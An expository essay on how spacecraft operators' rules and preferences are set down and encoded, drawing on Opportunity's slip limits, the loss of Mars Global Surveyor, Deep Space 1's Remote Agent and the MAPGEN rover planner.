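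The team had some reason to trust its predictions, because models based on tests on Earth had matched the rover's slip remarkably well in the pure sand of Eagle crater, where Opportunity landed. The models were much less reliable on mixed ground, including low ripples of sandy material. By driving across the plain without regular checks, the team was in effect assuming that nearly level ground would not trap the rover.

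After Purgatory, the operators made Opportunity check its slip during drives. If the wheels should have carried the rover a distance *c* and it moved a distance *d*, the slip is 1 − *d*/*c*. Zero means perfect grip, and 100 percent means the wheels are spinning but the rover isn't moving. Maimone and colleagues report values as high as 125 percent, at which a rover slides backwards by a quarter of the distance its wheels should have carried it forwards.

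The operators also set a slip limit of 30 percent. In June 2005, back near Purgatory, they planned two arcs of 25 centimetres each. Mars Daily reported that the first arc covered only 17.1 centimetres, a slip of 32 percent. This exceeded the limit, so the rover did not make the second arc, and the team spent the next sol on remote observations.

For longer drives, the team compromised between checking every step and not checking at all. Maxwell, one of the rover's drivers, told SpaceRef that Opportunity now stopped about every five metres to check for slip: "It slows us down, but it's safer." A 45-metre drive would need about nine checks, and if each took one step of visual odometry, the processing would total 27 minutes.

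*Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) describes a 45-metre drive planned for the Mars rover Opportunity that October. After the first five metres, the software measured a slip of 44.5 percent, above the 40 percent limit, and ended the drive. At that time the team could drive only every other sol. It used the next driving day to move the rover 5.3 metres back to solid rock, so two driving days produced almost no progress.

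The team learned at Purgatory that a modest ripple could hold a rover for weeks. The operators also had to decide how much distance they would give up for safety, because sand has no natural boundary at 30 or 40 percent slip. A lower limit would have stopped more drives that were going to succeed, and a higher one would have let the wheels dig deeper before anyone intervened. The limit rose between June and October, but this may have been as much because the ground was firmer as because the operators would accept more risk.

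### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

Anyone who writes a rule after a single accident has to choose which features of the accident to include. Opportunity's team chose to limit slip, which measures the danger directly and could be applied on any ground. A ban on entering Purgatory again would have been useless a few hundred metres further on, and a ban on crossing ripples would have kept the rover from Victoria crater, its destination a year later, because the route led through a field of them.

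Even so, Opportunity got stuck again in late May 2006. According to the Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, the rover was driving backwards to reposition itself when its rear wheels sank partway into the soil. The software ended the drive before the other wheels dug in far, and the mission's lead scientist judged the situation less serious than Purgatory. But *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) reports almost 24 metres of wheel spin with very little progress. Checks every five metres should have stopped a single drive well before that. The checks may have been further apart that day or failed to measure the slip, or the figure may combine several attempts. The slip checks did not remove the hazard, but this is not enough to show that the rule was too narrow.

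There is better evidence that slip checking could be too broad. Visual odometry needs recognisable features on the ground, and smooth sand has few. Maimone and colleagues explain that, from February 2005, operators could also limit how many times the software could fail to produce a measurement. In July 2005 this limit ended one of Opportunity's drives early, because the software was using the rover's own wheel tracks as a reference and had trouble following them. The rover may have had good grip. The team had chosen to stop the rover when its slip was unknown, which protects it but also ends some safe drives. The Sun monitor on Earth Observing-1 was too broad in a similar way, because it made no exception for the Earth's shadow.

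The lessons from Spirit also differ in breadth. The 800-kilobyte limit is easy to check, but it protects only against running out of one kind of memory. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) advises later projects, among other things, to verify their assumptions about how software behaves. That advice covers far more failures, but it is nearly impossible to check because a team must first notice its assumptions, and Spirit's developers had not noticed theirs about deleted files.

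The loss of the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor shows that written practice can be both too broad and too narrow within one incident. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), operators updated an antenna setting on the orbiter's two redundant control systems in September 2005. They entered the two values at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but the team was supposed to keep both systems identical, so it set out to correct the mismatch.

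In June 2006 the team sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could move and corrupted the direction the antenna would point in an emergency. The error caused no trouble until 2 November, when a command to move the arrays drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault protection software classified the array as stuck and turned the orbiter to an emergency orientation, which exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the software wrongly treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut off the battery's charging current. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and both were probably flat within 12 hours. The operators could not see what was happening because the antenna was pointing away from Earth.

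NASA's review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the mistake. The board's recommendations do not establish that any team changed a rule, so this loss is weaker evidence than Spirit or Purgatory of how incidents produce rules. It does show how existing rules can fail, because the procedures were too narrow to catch a wrong address and the practice of keeping both systems identical was arguably too broad. That practice had no exception for differences too small to matter, and the operators sent the fatal command to comply with it.

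## Remote Agent and the constraints its operators stated late

The operators of Mars Global Surveyor wrote every command themselves, including the one that led to the orbiter's loss. People who write commands can leave out an action they know to be unwise even if no rule forbids it, but software that makes its own plans can do so only if someone has given it the relevant knowledge. NASA engineers faced this problem with the Remote Agent, a program that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for a total of 35 hours in May 1999.

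Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and at JPL built the Remote Agent so that operators could send a spacecraft goals instead of command sequences. Deep Space 1 launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including the Remote Agent and an ion engine, which produces a weak thrust for days at a time.

### From goals to commands

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes three programs that work together. The planner chooses and schedules activities to reach the goals. The executive issues commands to carry out the plan. Livingstone, a diagnosis program, works out which parts of the spacecraft have failed.

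One goal in the experiment was to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit. In the planner's model, this required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures, and added a turn if the camera was pointing elsewhere. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's computer, and each plan contained 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out.

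The executive breaks each activity into commands and maintains the conditions it depends on. If the plan requires the camera to be on and the camera turns off, the executive tries to turn it back on. Livingstone compares sensor readings with its model's predictions and searches for the most likely faults that would explain any difference. It then looks for the least demanding repair. When no repair works, the executive abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requests a new plan that allows for the fault.

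These methods of reasoning were general, and the knowledge specific to Deep Space 1 was in separate models. The planner's domain model contained the flight rules, which the planner used to construct the plan, not just to check a finished command sequence. This made a missing rule more dangerous, because the planner could schedule anything its model permitted.

### A constraint on thrusting

The team wrote the planner's rules in a notation of its own, the Domain Description Language. A plan in this notation consists of parallel timelines, such as one for the engine and one for the direction in which the spacecraft points. Each timeline is a series of intervals, and a constraint specifies which other intervals must accompany a given one. Bernard and colleagues print the constraint for thrusting with the ion engine, which has four parts:

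| Notation | What the plan must contain |
|---|---|
| "met_by" standby | The engine is in standby until the moment thrusting starts |
| "meets" standby | The engine returns to standby at the moment thrusting ends |
| "contained_by" constant pointing | The spacecraft holds the required heading the whole time |
| Power, "+ 2416 Used" | Thrusting adds 2,416 watts to the power in use |

Suppose the planner is considering a period of thrusting from 10:00 to 16:00. The plan needs one standby interval that ends at exactly 10:00 and another that starts at exactly 16:00. The spacecraft must be on the right heading by 10:00 and hold it until at least 16:00. A related constraint requires a permitted turn before and after each period of constant pointing. The attitude control software calculates how long the turn will take. If the turn would end at 10:05, the planner has to start the turn earlier or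 the thrusting later.

The planner also adds up the power that all the activities in the plan would use at each moment. Thrusting uses 2,416 watts, so the planner can accept it only when the solar panels supply enough for thrusting and everything else running at the time. The operations team predicts the supply and sends that figure with the goals. If the figure is 2,400 watts, thrusting alone exceeds it by 16 watts, so the planner must refuse any plan that includes thrusting, however the other activities are arranged. If it is 2,500 watts, the planner can accept thrusting as long as everything else uses no more than 84 watts.

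An engineer who knew the prediction was cautious might have accepted a shortfall of less than 1 percent. The planner could not, because the constraint has no tolerance and doesn't include the rationale anyone would need to work out a safe one.

The constraint also applies to each period of thrusting separately, so a plan could satisfy it while running the engine for several days in total. It doesn't show how much thrusting the operators wanted.

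### Getting rules from specialists

Before the planner could use a flight rule, someone had to learn the rule and write it in the planner's notation. Researchers call this knowledge acquisition, and Bernard and colleagues describe it as a common bottleneck in artificial intelligence. Smith, Rajan and Muscettola (1997), in *Knowledge acquisition for the onboard planner of an autonomous spacecraft*, had already concluded that the field needed better methods and tools for acquiring and validating such knowledge.

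The team's division of labor made the bottleneck worse. One group modeled every subsystem for the planner, a second for the executive and a third for Livingstone, so anyone who wanted to know how the Remote Agent operated the camera had to talk to three people. Writing goals was even harder, a "black art" that only one or two team members could perform.

Bernard and colleagues advise future teams to have spacecraft experts write the models themselves, using simpler languages and tools the experts already know. They also suggest that one group write all the models of a subsystem, with systems engineers handling matters that affect the whole spacecraft, such as how to share power. Having experts write the models would remove a step in which a programmer can misunderstand them. It would help less with conditions that experts take for granted, since they could leave these out of a model as easily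 as out of an interview.

Martin Feather, who wrote software to check the planner's output, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. He was not an expert on the planner, and the experts had little time. *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, which he wrote with Smith, explains that he went as far as he could alone before asking each question. He also worked from a plan that an expert had already judged correct. If his program reported a fault in that plan, he had probably misunderstood something, and he could ask the expert about that point. The complete example thus helped him find gaps in his knowledge that he could not have listed in advance.

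The Remote Agent's 1995 prototype was meant to work with as little human involvement as possible, according to *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues. Working with ground operators led its developers to add ways to update goals during a mission, give commands at several levels of detail, and correct the software's information about the spacecraft, for example by reporting a faulty sensor.

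That contact mostly ended in 1997. In March of that year, Deep Space 1 adopted flight software from Mars Pathfinder, and the Remote Agent became an experiment of at most six days. The developers had to minimize their dealings with the flight team. After they agreed on the software interfaces that December, they had no significant interaction with the flight team until February 1999, three months before the experiment.

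### The objections of March 1999

The developers had designed their test scenarios in mid-1997 and hardly changed them for a year and a half. In the main scenario, the Remote Agent would control the spacecraft for six days, taking navigation pictures, running the ion engine and responding to failures that the team simulated with false sensor readings. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the resulting plan included switching the camera off three times and thrusting for about four days.

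In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project analysed the six-day plan and objected to the Remote Agent switching the camera off after each use, because it was concerned about thermal effects. The project also limited thrusting to 12 hours, about an eighth of what the plan contained, so that the spacecraft would be on course for an asteroid encounter in July.

The developers responded with a new two-day scenario and changed the Remote Agent's goals to limit the thrusting. One of its two goals was now to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

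For the camera, they reused a failure from the six-day scenario, in which false readings made the camera's switch appear stuck on and the planner had to make a new plan with the camera running. Later in that scenario, the operators would report that the switch was working again. In the two-day scenario, the switch appeared stuck throughout, so the Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

This needed no change to the domain model, and Nayak and colleagues say the project viewed the speed of the response very favourably. But the response gave the Remote Agent false information about the hardware instead of telling it what the operators wanted. If someone had reported the switch repaired, as the original scenario required, the planner could have scheduled the camera to switch off again. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes the stuck camera only as one of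 four simulated failures that tested the software, but the failure also enforced a constraint that the operators had stated two months before the flight.

### Why a finished plan brought out the objections

The planner's model required the camera to be on and pointed at the target for each picture, but didn't require it to stay on between pictures. An engineer asked for the rules of taking pictures could have answered fully without mentioning what should happen between them. To object in advance, somebody would have had to imagine the planner repeatedly switching the camera off and on, and consider how that would affect the camera's temperature. The six-day plan listed the switching, so a reader only had to notice it.

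The thrusting limit was a different kind of omission. Everyone presumably wanted Deep Space 1 to reach its asteroid, but no one could have derived a 12-hour limit from that in 1997, because the number depended on where the spacecraft was in the spring of 1999 and how much its path could change before July. Even a perfect interview in 1997 would have produced only the general condition that thrusting must still let the spacecraft reach the asteroid. Once the operators had the plan, they could compare a specific amount of thrust with the spacecraft's current trajectory.

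In both cases, the finished plan also showed the combined effect of many choices. The project could have accepted one switch-off or a few hours of thrusting but objected to three switch-offs or four days of thrusting. Constraints on one activity at a time, like the published one on thrusting, don't show these totals.

However, the developers' isolation may also explain the timing of the objections. They came about a month after regular contact resumed, so the flight team might have raised them much earlier if it had been working with the developers throughout. The approaching flight also gave the project more reason to look closely. The developers had explained how the experiment was expected to behave at a review in September 1998, and the scenarios did not change then. This suggests that a general explanation was less effective than a detailed plan, but the two reviews took place at different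 times and under different pressures. Two objections from one mission illustrate how a concrete plan can help, but they are too few to show how much.

### Testing plans against a second list

The Remote Agent's planner could fail by running out of time before it found a plan, or by producing a plan that its operators would reject. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested for both. The team varied 20 inputs, including the starting time, the state of the camera and the length of turns. It changed one value at a time from a case known to work, and also tried every pair of the chosen values together. For example, it set the power prediction to 1,500, 2,400 or 2,500 watts, and the last two are on either side of the 2,416 watts that thrusting needs.

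One round of 289 test cases took about six work-weeks, including half a day of computer time. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases, largely because the model and interfaces kept changing. They spent most of the remaining time working out why cases had failed.

Feather's program checked whether each plan was correct. It loaded the plan into a database and translated more than 200 of the planner's timing constraints into database queries. One constraint required every idle period of the engine to lead directly into a period of thrusting. In logic, this is

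∀*x* (Idle(*x*) → ∃*y* (Thrust(*y*) ∧ Meets(*x*, *y*)))

or, in words, for every idle period *x* there is a thrusting period *y* that starts exactly when *x* ends. A plan with no idle periods satisfies this automatically, so the program reported such empty passes separately. Otherwise a tester could have mistaken a rule that had never applied for one that the planner had obeyed.

These queries could catch a planner that failed to enforce its own model, but they could not find anything missing from the model. As Smith and colleagues put it, "there is little point in validating the model against itself." Suppose the model contains a hundred constraints and the operators also want a condition that nobody wrote down. If the planner makes a plan that satisfies the hundred constraints but violates the unwritten condition, a checker built from the model will test only those hundred constraints and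 pass the plan.

The team therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements directly in logic and asked spacecraft engineers to review English versions of them. These requirements could expose a gap in the model only if they included the missing condition. The planning team wrote both the model and the requirements, so the two probably had many of the same gaps. If each had independently left out one condition in ten, only one in a hundred would have been missing from both. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements might have been incomplete and their English versions wrong.

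A second description also helped with rules that the planner's notation could not express directly. Feather and Smith explain that the modellers sometimes had to split an obvious rule into several constraints. Smith could then write the original rule as a single query and check that the constraints together had the intended effect.

Engineers responsible for the spacecraft's subsystems also read records of what the Remote Agent did in simulations of the expected scenarios. Such readers can object to something on neither list, as the project did in March. But they can read only a small number of plans, and the planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs.

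The testers had gaps in their own knowledge too. They assumed that a turn would last between 30 seconds and 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. The planner's rule was correct in this case, because it took the duration from the attitude control software, but the testers chose too narrow a range of values to test. One fault depended on the combination of the turn's length, the engine's start-up time and the time left before the next navigation pictures, so testing pairs of values could not reliably find it.

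The new scenario made such problems more likely. The six-day plan had spare time between activities, but the two-day plan had almost none, so the planner more often had to undo its choices and try again, and sometimes it could not finish within the time limit. The developers then tested 88 starting times near the points where the form of the plan would change. They concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of the 172,800 possible starting times (one for each second of the two days), or roughly 14 minutes in total. The team prepared procedures for such a failure.

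### New flight rules instead of changes to the model

From January 1999, anyone who wanted to change the Remote Agent's software had to persuade a board of senior team members. The board received 66 requests and rejected 18 of them, including six of the last ten. The team would have had to test the whole system again after any correction, and they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems.

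Bernard and colleagues say that the team was also unable to encode late changes in the spacecraft's requirements and operating procedures in the domain model, because each change would have required retesting. Different parts of the model sometimes rested on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down, so even a small change could have unexpected effects. In some cases the team left the model alone and adopted a flight rule that kept the spacecraft out of the situation where the change would have mattered.

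The Remote Agent was supposed to move flight rules from documents into software, but here people had to follow new rules because of its limitations. Lutz and Mikulski's advice against relying on procedures applies to these rules too, though the risk was small in an experiment that lasted a few days.

### The flight and the deadlock

The Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May 1999, California time. At first, its planner searched for a plan in a different order from the one the developers had seen on the ground, which worried them. They later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroids differed from the one in their test system, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues admit that their unease resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomous software.

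The camera failure and the new plan went as expected, and the Remote Agent started the ion engine. The next morning the operators realised that the Remote Agent had not turned the engine off. Deep Space 1 was in no danger, but the operators gathered information and ended the run. By then the experiment had met about 70 percent of its objectives.

The cause was a deadlock in the executive, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) each waited for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the error had the same form as one they had found in another part of the executive in 1997. There, a thread checked whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, went to sleep until the next signal. If a signal arrived after the check but before the thread was asleep, the thread missed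 it. To prevent this, programmers put the check and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, but the code that failed in flight had no critical section.

The deadlock required very unlikely timing and, according to JPL, had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues had found the similar error with a model checker, a program that goes through every order in which the threads could act. To make this possible, they had first reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model.

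In the deadlock, the plan correctly included the end of thrusting, as the operators wanted, but the executive failed to carry it out. Missing constraints did not cause this failure, so more interviews or a longer list of flight rules would not have prevented it. A model checker would not have revealed that the operators wanted the camera left on. It can search every possible behaviour for a violation, but only after someone has stated the condition to check. In 1997 one such condition was that a task must release everything it has reserved before it ends.

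The developers wrote a correction within a day, along with a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The project accepted the scenario but rejected the correction because it thought the correction needed more testing. The second run took place on 21 May. A message about the engine's state never reached the Remote Agent, so the software's record no longer matched the engine's actual state. The developers had known the software was vulnerable to lost messages and had decided not to fix this for the experiment. The mismatch did no harm, and the team met the rest of its objectives.

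Those objectives included making plans on board, making new ones after a failure and recovering from faults. The flight showed that the Remote Agent could do all of this on a real spacecraft. It was a weaker test of whether the model contained everything the operators cared about, because they had already reviewed the scenario and restricted it to what they would accept. Engineers have since put planners on other spacecraft, and those planners have had to follow their operators' wishes for much longer.

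### How much the models had to change

Bernard and colleagues write that, "contrary to much concern," the Remote Agent's high-level models needed little tuning, which seems to contradict the events of March. The team had built the first versions before April 1997. Over the next year and a half, the models for the executive and Livingstone did not change, and the planner's model changed only to make its search more efficient. When the flight team later supplied details of its software, the developers could usually handle them in the executive without changing the planner's model.

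This is largely because the rules are described at a high level. A rule that the engine must be in standby before it thrusts still holds if an engineer revises the start-up commands. A team can therefore record such rules while the spacecraft's design is still changing, with less risk of wasted work.

The team's problem reports appear less encouraging. Its members filed 580 in two years, including 233 on the planner, and about 45 percent of those 233, or roughly 105, concerned the planner's model. They can't all have been missing constraints. In most of the problems found in the last few months, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in time. But Smith and colleagues recorded about 30 changes to the details that the planner's activities and goals had to specify. They say that such additions usually served new constraints or helped the search, so the model was probably not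 quite as stable as the team's conclusion suggests.

During the stable period, the developers had little contact with the flight team, so few people could tell them that something was missing. Once contact resumed, the new demands led to changes in the goals, the simulated failure and the flight rules rather than the model, partly because retesting a changed model was no longer practical. The experiment is therefore good evidence that engineers can describe early on how a spacecraft works, and that the description will last. It is much weaker evidence that they can do the same for what the operators want, because the team met the operators' two best-documented late demands without writing either into the model.

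## Rover planning with MAPGEN and the preferences left out of its model

The Remote Agent made its plans on board, so its operators had to settle what they wanted before the flight. MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator), a later NASA planner, ran on Earth, where engineers used it every day to plan the activities of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. "Mixed-initiative" means that the person and the software build the plan together.

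MAPGEN combined two older programs. APGEN, from JPL, displayed a plan and flagged rule violations. EUROPA, from Ames, did the automated planning. SpaceNews reports that an earlier version of EUROPA flew as part of the Remote Agent.

### From requests to a plan

Each day, the scientists requested observations and gave each request one of five priority levels. They had only a rough idea of the power and time available, so the mission encouraged them to request more than the rover could do. Engineers added their own activities, such as heater tests. The flight rules were already in MAPGEN's domain model.

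An engineer called the Tactical Activity Planner (TAP) then built the schedule. The newcomer in *My first day roving on Mars* was training for this job, which meant attending the morning meeting where the scientists set the day's goals, then working out a plan with specialists in areas such as instruments, temperature and driving. During the main mission, the ground team had 19.5 hours to get from new data to finished commands, according to Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*.

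MAPGEN placed the requested activities, added whatever they depended on, such as waking the rover's computer, and enforced the constraints. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. APGEN alone would let a user put the picture at 10:45 and then show a warning, but MAPGEN would not let the user drag it past 10:30.

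If the requests did not all fit, MAPGEN left out some with lower priorities. One observation at a higher level counted for more than any number at lower levels, so a scientist who would have traded one top-priority picture for ten slightly less important ones could not enter that preference. MAPGEN also stopped trying to place an activity once the search took more effort than the activity's priority allowed. This kept the program fast, but a request could be missing from the plan even when there was room for it.

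### Rules, daily needs and arbitrary choices

The constraints in a finished plan came from three sources:

| Constraint | Who or what added it | Example | What it shows about the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model constraint | Engineers, in the domain model | The arm may not move while the rover drives | A limit they want every plan to respect |
| Daily constraint | Scientists or the TAP, for one day's plan | Finish the drive to a particular rock by 13:30 | What they needed that day |
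| Expedient constraint | The planner, while searching for a plan | Switch on a spectrometer before a relay session | Only that the two must not overlap |

The model constraints included many of the flight rules, along with plain facts, such as that the computer must be on during a drive. Scientists used daily constraints to record what would make their data useful. *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) gives the example of photographing the arm after it has placed an instrument. The rover has to wait at least two minutes for vibrations to die down, then take the picture before the arm moves again.

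The planner added the expedient constraints itself, without anyone requesting them. If two activities must not overlap, either one can go first, but the planner's method of handling time could not represent that choice, so it picked an order and enforced it like any other constraint.

These choices could be mistaken for the operators' preferences. Suppose a researcher studied a year of finished plans and found that the spectrometer usually came on before the relay session. The operators might have wanted this order, but the planner might also have produced it, because it favoured whichever order moved activities least from their earlier times, some of which were placeholders. If the operators had no such preference, a new planner built to respect it would reject good plans needlessly. Any statistical method that learns from people's choices would have to exclude choices like these.

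### The heater and the camera

MAPGEN represented timing as a simple temporal network, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl described in 1991. Each start or end of an activity is a point in the network, and each constraint limits the time between two points.

Take a camera that needs warming up. Its heater must start between 8:00 and 8:30 and run for 30 minutes. The camera must start between 9:20 and 9:40, and no more than five minutes after the heater stops. If *h* is the heater's start, *e* its end and *c* the camera's start, all in minutes after 8:00, the constraints are:

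- 0 ≤ *h* ≤ 30
- *e* − *h* = 30
- 0 ≤ *c* − *e* ≤ 5
- 80 ≤ *c* ≤ 100

The heater stops at minute 60 (9:00) at the latest, so the camera must start by minute 65 (9:05). But the camera must not start before minute 80 (9:20). The latest allowed start is 15 minutes before the earliest, so no schedule can satisfy all the constraints.

Software finds the contradiction by adding up limits around a loop. From 8:00, it adds the heater's latest start, its running time and the longest permitted gap, then subtracts the camera's earliest start:

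30 + 30 + 5 − 80 = −15

A negative total means the constraints in the loop cannot all hold. If no loop in the network has a negative total, a schedule exists.

Now suppose the heater can start between 8:50 and 9:10, so that 50 ≤ *h* ≤ 70. It then stops between 9:20 and 9:40, which matches the camera's window. The same loop gives 70 + 30 + 5 − 80 = 25. In the other direction, subtracting the shortest gap, the running time and the heater's earliest start from the camera's latest start gives 100 − 0 − 30 − 50 = 20. Neither total is negative, so a valid schedule exists. For example, the heater can run from 9:00 to 9:30 and the camera can start at 9:32.

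MAPGEN displayed one schedule but kept track of the whole range of valid ones. In this example, the heater can start at any time from 8:50 to 9:10. Once the TAP fixes it at 9:00, the camera activity can move only between 9:30 and 9:35, and MAPGEN would stop the user from dragging it outside that range.

The arithmetic doesn't show which constraint should be relaxed. In the original version, the team could also have let the camera start at 9:05 or allowed a gap of 20 minutes. If the camera needs a certain light and the heater's window is only a habit, the team should change the heater's window, but the inequalities are the same whatever the reasons behind them.

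### An observation blocked by an arbitrary order

*Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) describes a similar conflict from the rover mission. A TAP tried to add a reading with the APXS, one of the two spectrometers on the rover's arm. The plan already contained another APXS reading, followed by a measurement with the other spectrometer, the Mössbauer. The scientists' constraints required the new reading to come before both.

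The planner had earlier scheduled the Mössbauer to switch on before a session with a relay orbiter, because the two could not overlap. Everything up to that point therefore had to fit into the roughly 12 hours and 28 minutes between the start of the plan and the relay session. With the new reading, it needed just over 17 hours, so MAPGEN could not add it.

This conflict had 49 links in the mission's own model. Bresina and Morris translated it into a simpler model, where it had 30, and then merged related links until nine remained. Even those nine might have confused the TAP, because MAPGEN's interface did not show the planner's arbitrary orderings.

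Their research version of MAPGEN gave a short explanation and recommended removing the Mössbauer measurement, adding the new reading and then putting the Mössbauer back. When they did this, the planner moved the Mössbauer to after the relay session and everything fitted. Without the recommendation, a TAP in a hurry might have dropped one of the readings, and anyone who studied the plan later might have concluded that the scientists cared least about that one.

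### More than 100 constraints

APGEN's interface was not designed for entering constraints that applied to one day, so the developers built a separate program, the Constraint Editor. The day's lead scientist and an engineer used it to enter the constraints, which MAPGEN then enforced. NASA Ames Research Center (2008) calls translating scientific intent into constraints one of the most time-consuming parts of daily planning.

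The NASA Ames Research Center team that designed the editor found that scientists could not keep all the constraints, often more than 100, in their heads. The heater example helps explain why. Any three of its four constraints can hold together but all four cannot, so a person comparing them in pairs would never find the conflict. Among 100 constraints there are 4,950 pairs but about 3.9 million groups of four, and a real conflict can involve far more than four. A computer does not have to try every group, because a standard shortest-path algorithm also detects negative loops quickly.

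Scientists could also forget to enter a constraint. To measure how the atmosphere changes, for example, they might need three images taken an hour apart. If nobody enters the spacing, a planner can schedule all three in a row without breaking any rule, and the images will be useless for that purpose. The designers concluded that users needed to see which activities had constraints and whether the developing plan was correct. Such a display could draw attention to an activity without constraints, but only a scientist could tell whether it needed one.

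The designers also had to train experienced scientists and engineers who were used to sequencing plans by hand. Someone scheduling three images by hand can put them an hour apart without writing down that the hour matters. With an automated planner, someone has to enter that spacing as a constraint, or it is missing from the model.

### Why users rarely chose "plan all"

MAPGEN had a function called "plan all", which automatically tried to fit as many of the requests as possible into a plan. Bresina and colleagues report that it worked well and that its plans contained a near-optimal number of observations. Even so, the TAPs rarely used it.

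One reason was that its plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain to the people who had to approve them. The plans were also often worse in ways that neither the domain model nor the priorities covered. Scientists had preferences about when observations should happen and which cuts would do the least harm when power or time ran short. The team also cared about how a plan used the rover's resources over the day and how complicated it would be to turn into command sequences. The last preference concerns the team's workload, so even a perfect model of the rover would have left it out.

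The developers considered it infeasible to encode everything that made a plan good. They therefore rejected the traditional arrangement, in which an operator loads the goals, presses a button and waits for a complete plan.

The TAPs may have avoided "plan all" because they could not explain its plans, because the plans ignored things people wanted, or both. A better explanation facility would have solved the first problem but only made the second easier to see. The developers do not separate the two causes in their account or say how often anyone used the function. However, early user tests had shown that people struggled to analyse a complete automatic plan under time pressure, so the difficulty of explaining the plans probably mattered in its own right.

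### Building a plan in small steps

The TAPs often selected a few requests and had MAPGEN add them to the existing plan. Repeating this gave a result similar to "plan all", but the TAPs understood the plan and could adjust it as it grew. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any time.

For closer control, a TAP could choose an approximate time for a single activity, and MAPGEN would look for the nearest time that worked. The TAP could also drag an activity, and the activities that depended on it moved too. A "super-move" temporarily lifted the planner's arbitrary orderings so that the TAP could swap two activities. Anything the TAP removed went back to the "hopper", a list of requests not in the plan.

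Users disliked it when a small addition rearranged the whole day. MAPGEN therefore kept a reference schedule, which recorded when each activity had last been scheduled, and stayed as close to it as the constraints allowed. If a TAP had put a picture at 12:00 and a new constraint required it to start between 12:20 and 14:00, MAPGEN would normally move it to 12:20.

Scientists told the TAPs some of their preferences, and the TAPs tried to satisfy them if they had time. The reference schedule let users express some preferences without putting them into words. A TAP who knew that a scientist wanted a reading near noon could drag it there, and MAPGEN would try to keep it there during later changes. But MAPGEN stored only the new position, not the reason for it, so moving a reading to noon one day did not give the planner a general preference for noon.

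An edit is good evidence that the user preferred the new plan to the old one, but the reason can be hard to tell. A TAP who moves a reading from 10:30 to noon may want better light, more solar power or room for another activity in the morning. If a constraint forces other activities to move with the reading, their new times aren't evidence of what the TAP wanted. An activity the TAP leaves alone may already be in the right place, or the TAP may not have considered it.

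Pinning, which fixed an activity at a set time, could be just as ambiguous. Bresina and Morris say TAPs usually pinned engineering activities such as communication sessions, but also pinned science activities while fine-tuning a plan. A pinned time might come from an orbiter's pass overhead, as with a relay session, or from somebody's judgement about when to make an observation, and MAPGEN treated both as the same type of constraint.

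### The approval meeting

Once the plan was complete, the TAP presented it at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with at most minor changes. The TAP had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity.

This meeting regularly let people object to a specific plan, as the March 1999 review had done once for the Remote Agent. For instance, a scientist who had never mentioned the spacing of three atmospheric images could see that they were bunched together at the start of the afternoon.

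The meeting worked best when the TAP could explain the plan. If a scientist asked to move an observation, someone had to know whether its position came from a flight rule, another scientist's request or an arbitrary choice by the planner. A TAP who had built the plan in small steps was more likely to know. An automatic plan could therefore be less useful even if it included a few more observations, because the team would have found it harder to correct.

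### The effect on science return

Mission staff estimated that MAPGEN increased the science from the rovers by 20 to 40 percent, according to a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews. The program took three years and $3.25 million to develop.

The announcement gives no method for the estimate, and the range is wide. A proper test would have compared plans made with and without MAPGEN from the same requests. *A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations* (Chien, Johnston and colleagues, 2012) lists gains for several other planning systems, such as an increase of more than 30 percent in the use of the Hubble Space Telescope for observations, but for MAPGEN it reports only that the rover mission used it.

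If the estimate is roughly right, most of the gain came without "plan all". Enforcing the rules automatically and placing small groups of activities probably saved the TAPs enough time to try more ambitious plans. Bresina and Morris (2007) say in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that the team was still using MAPGEN after more than two years, and that lessons from it influenced the design of a planning system for the later rover Curiosity. Perseverance now has an onboard planner that can adjust to unexpected temperatures and to activities that finish early or late (Hazelrig, 2025, *Simple Planner*).

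### What the developers wanted to fix

Bresina and colleagues published a list of MAPGEN's shortcomings in 2005, when both rovers were still working. The developers already knew about some of them before landing. Others came up during operations, when strict control of software changes often prevented a quick fix.

| Shortcoming | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| MAPGEN did not clearly explain why an activity would not fit | Summarise the conflict and let users expand the details |
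| Scientists could enter required times but hardly any preferred ones | Add preferences for times and for the gaps between activities |
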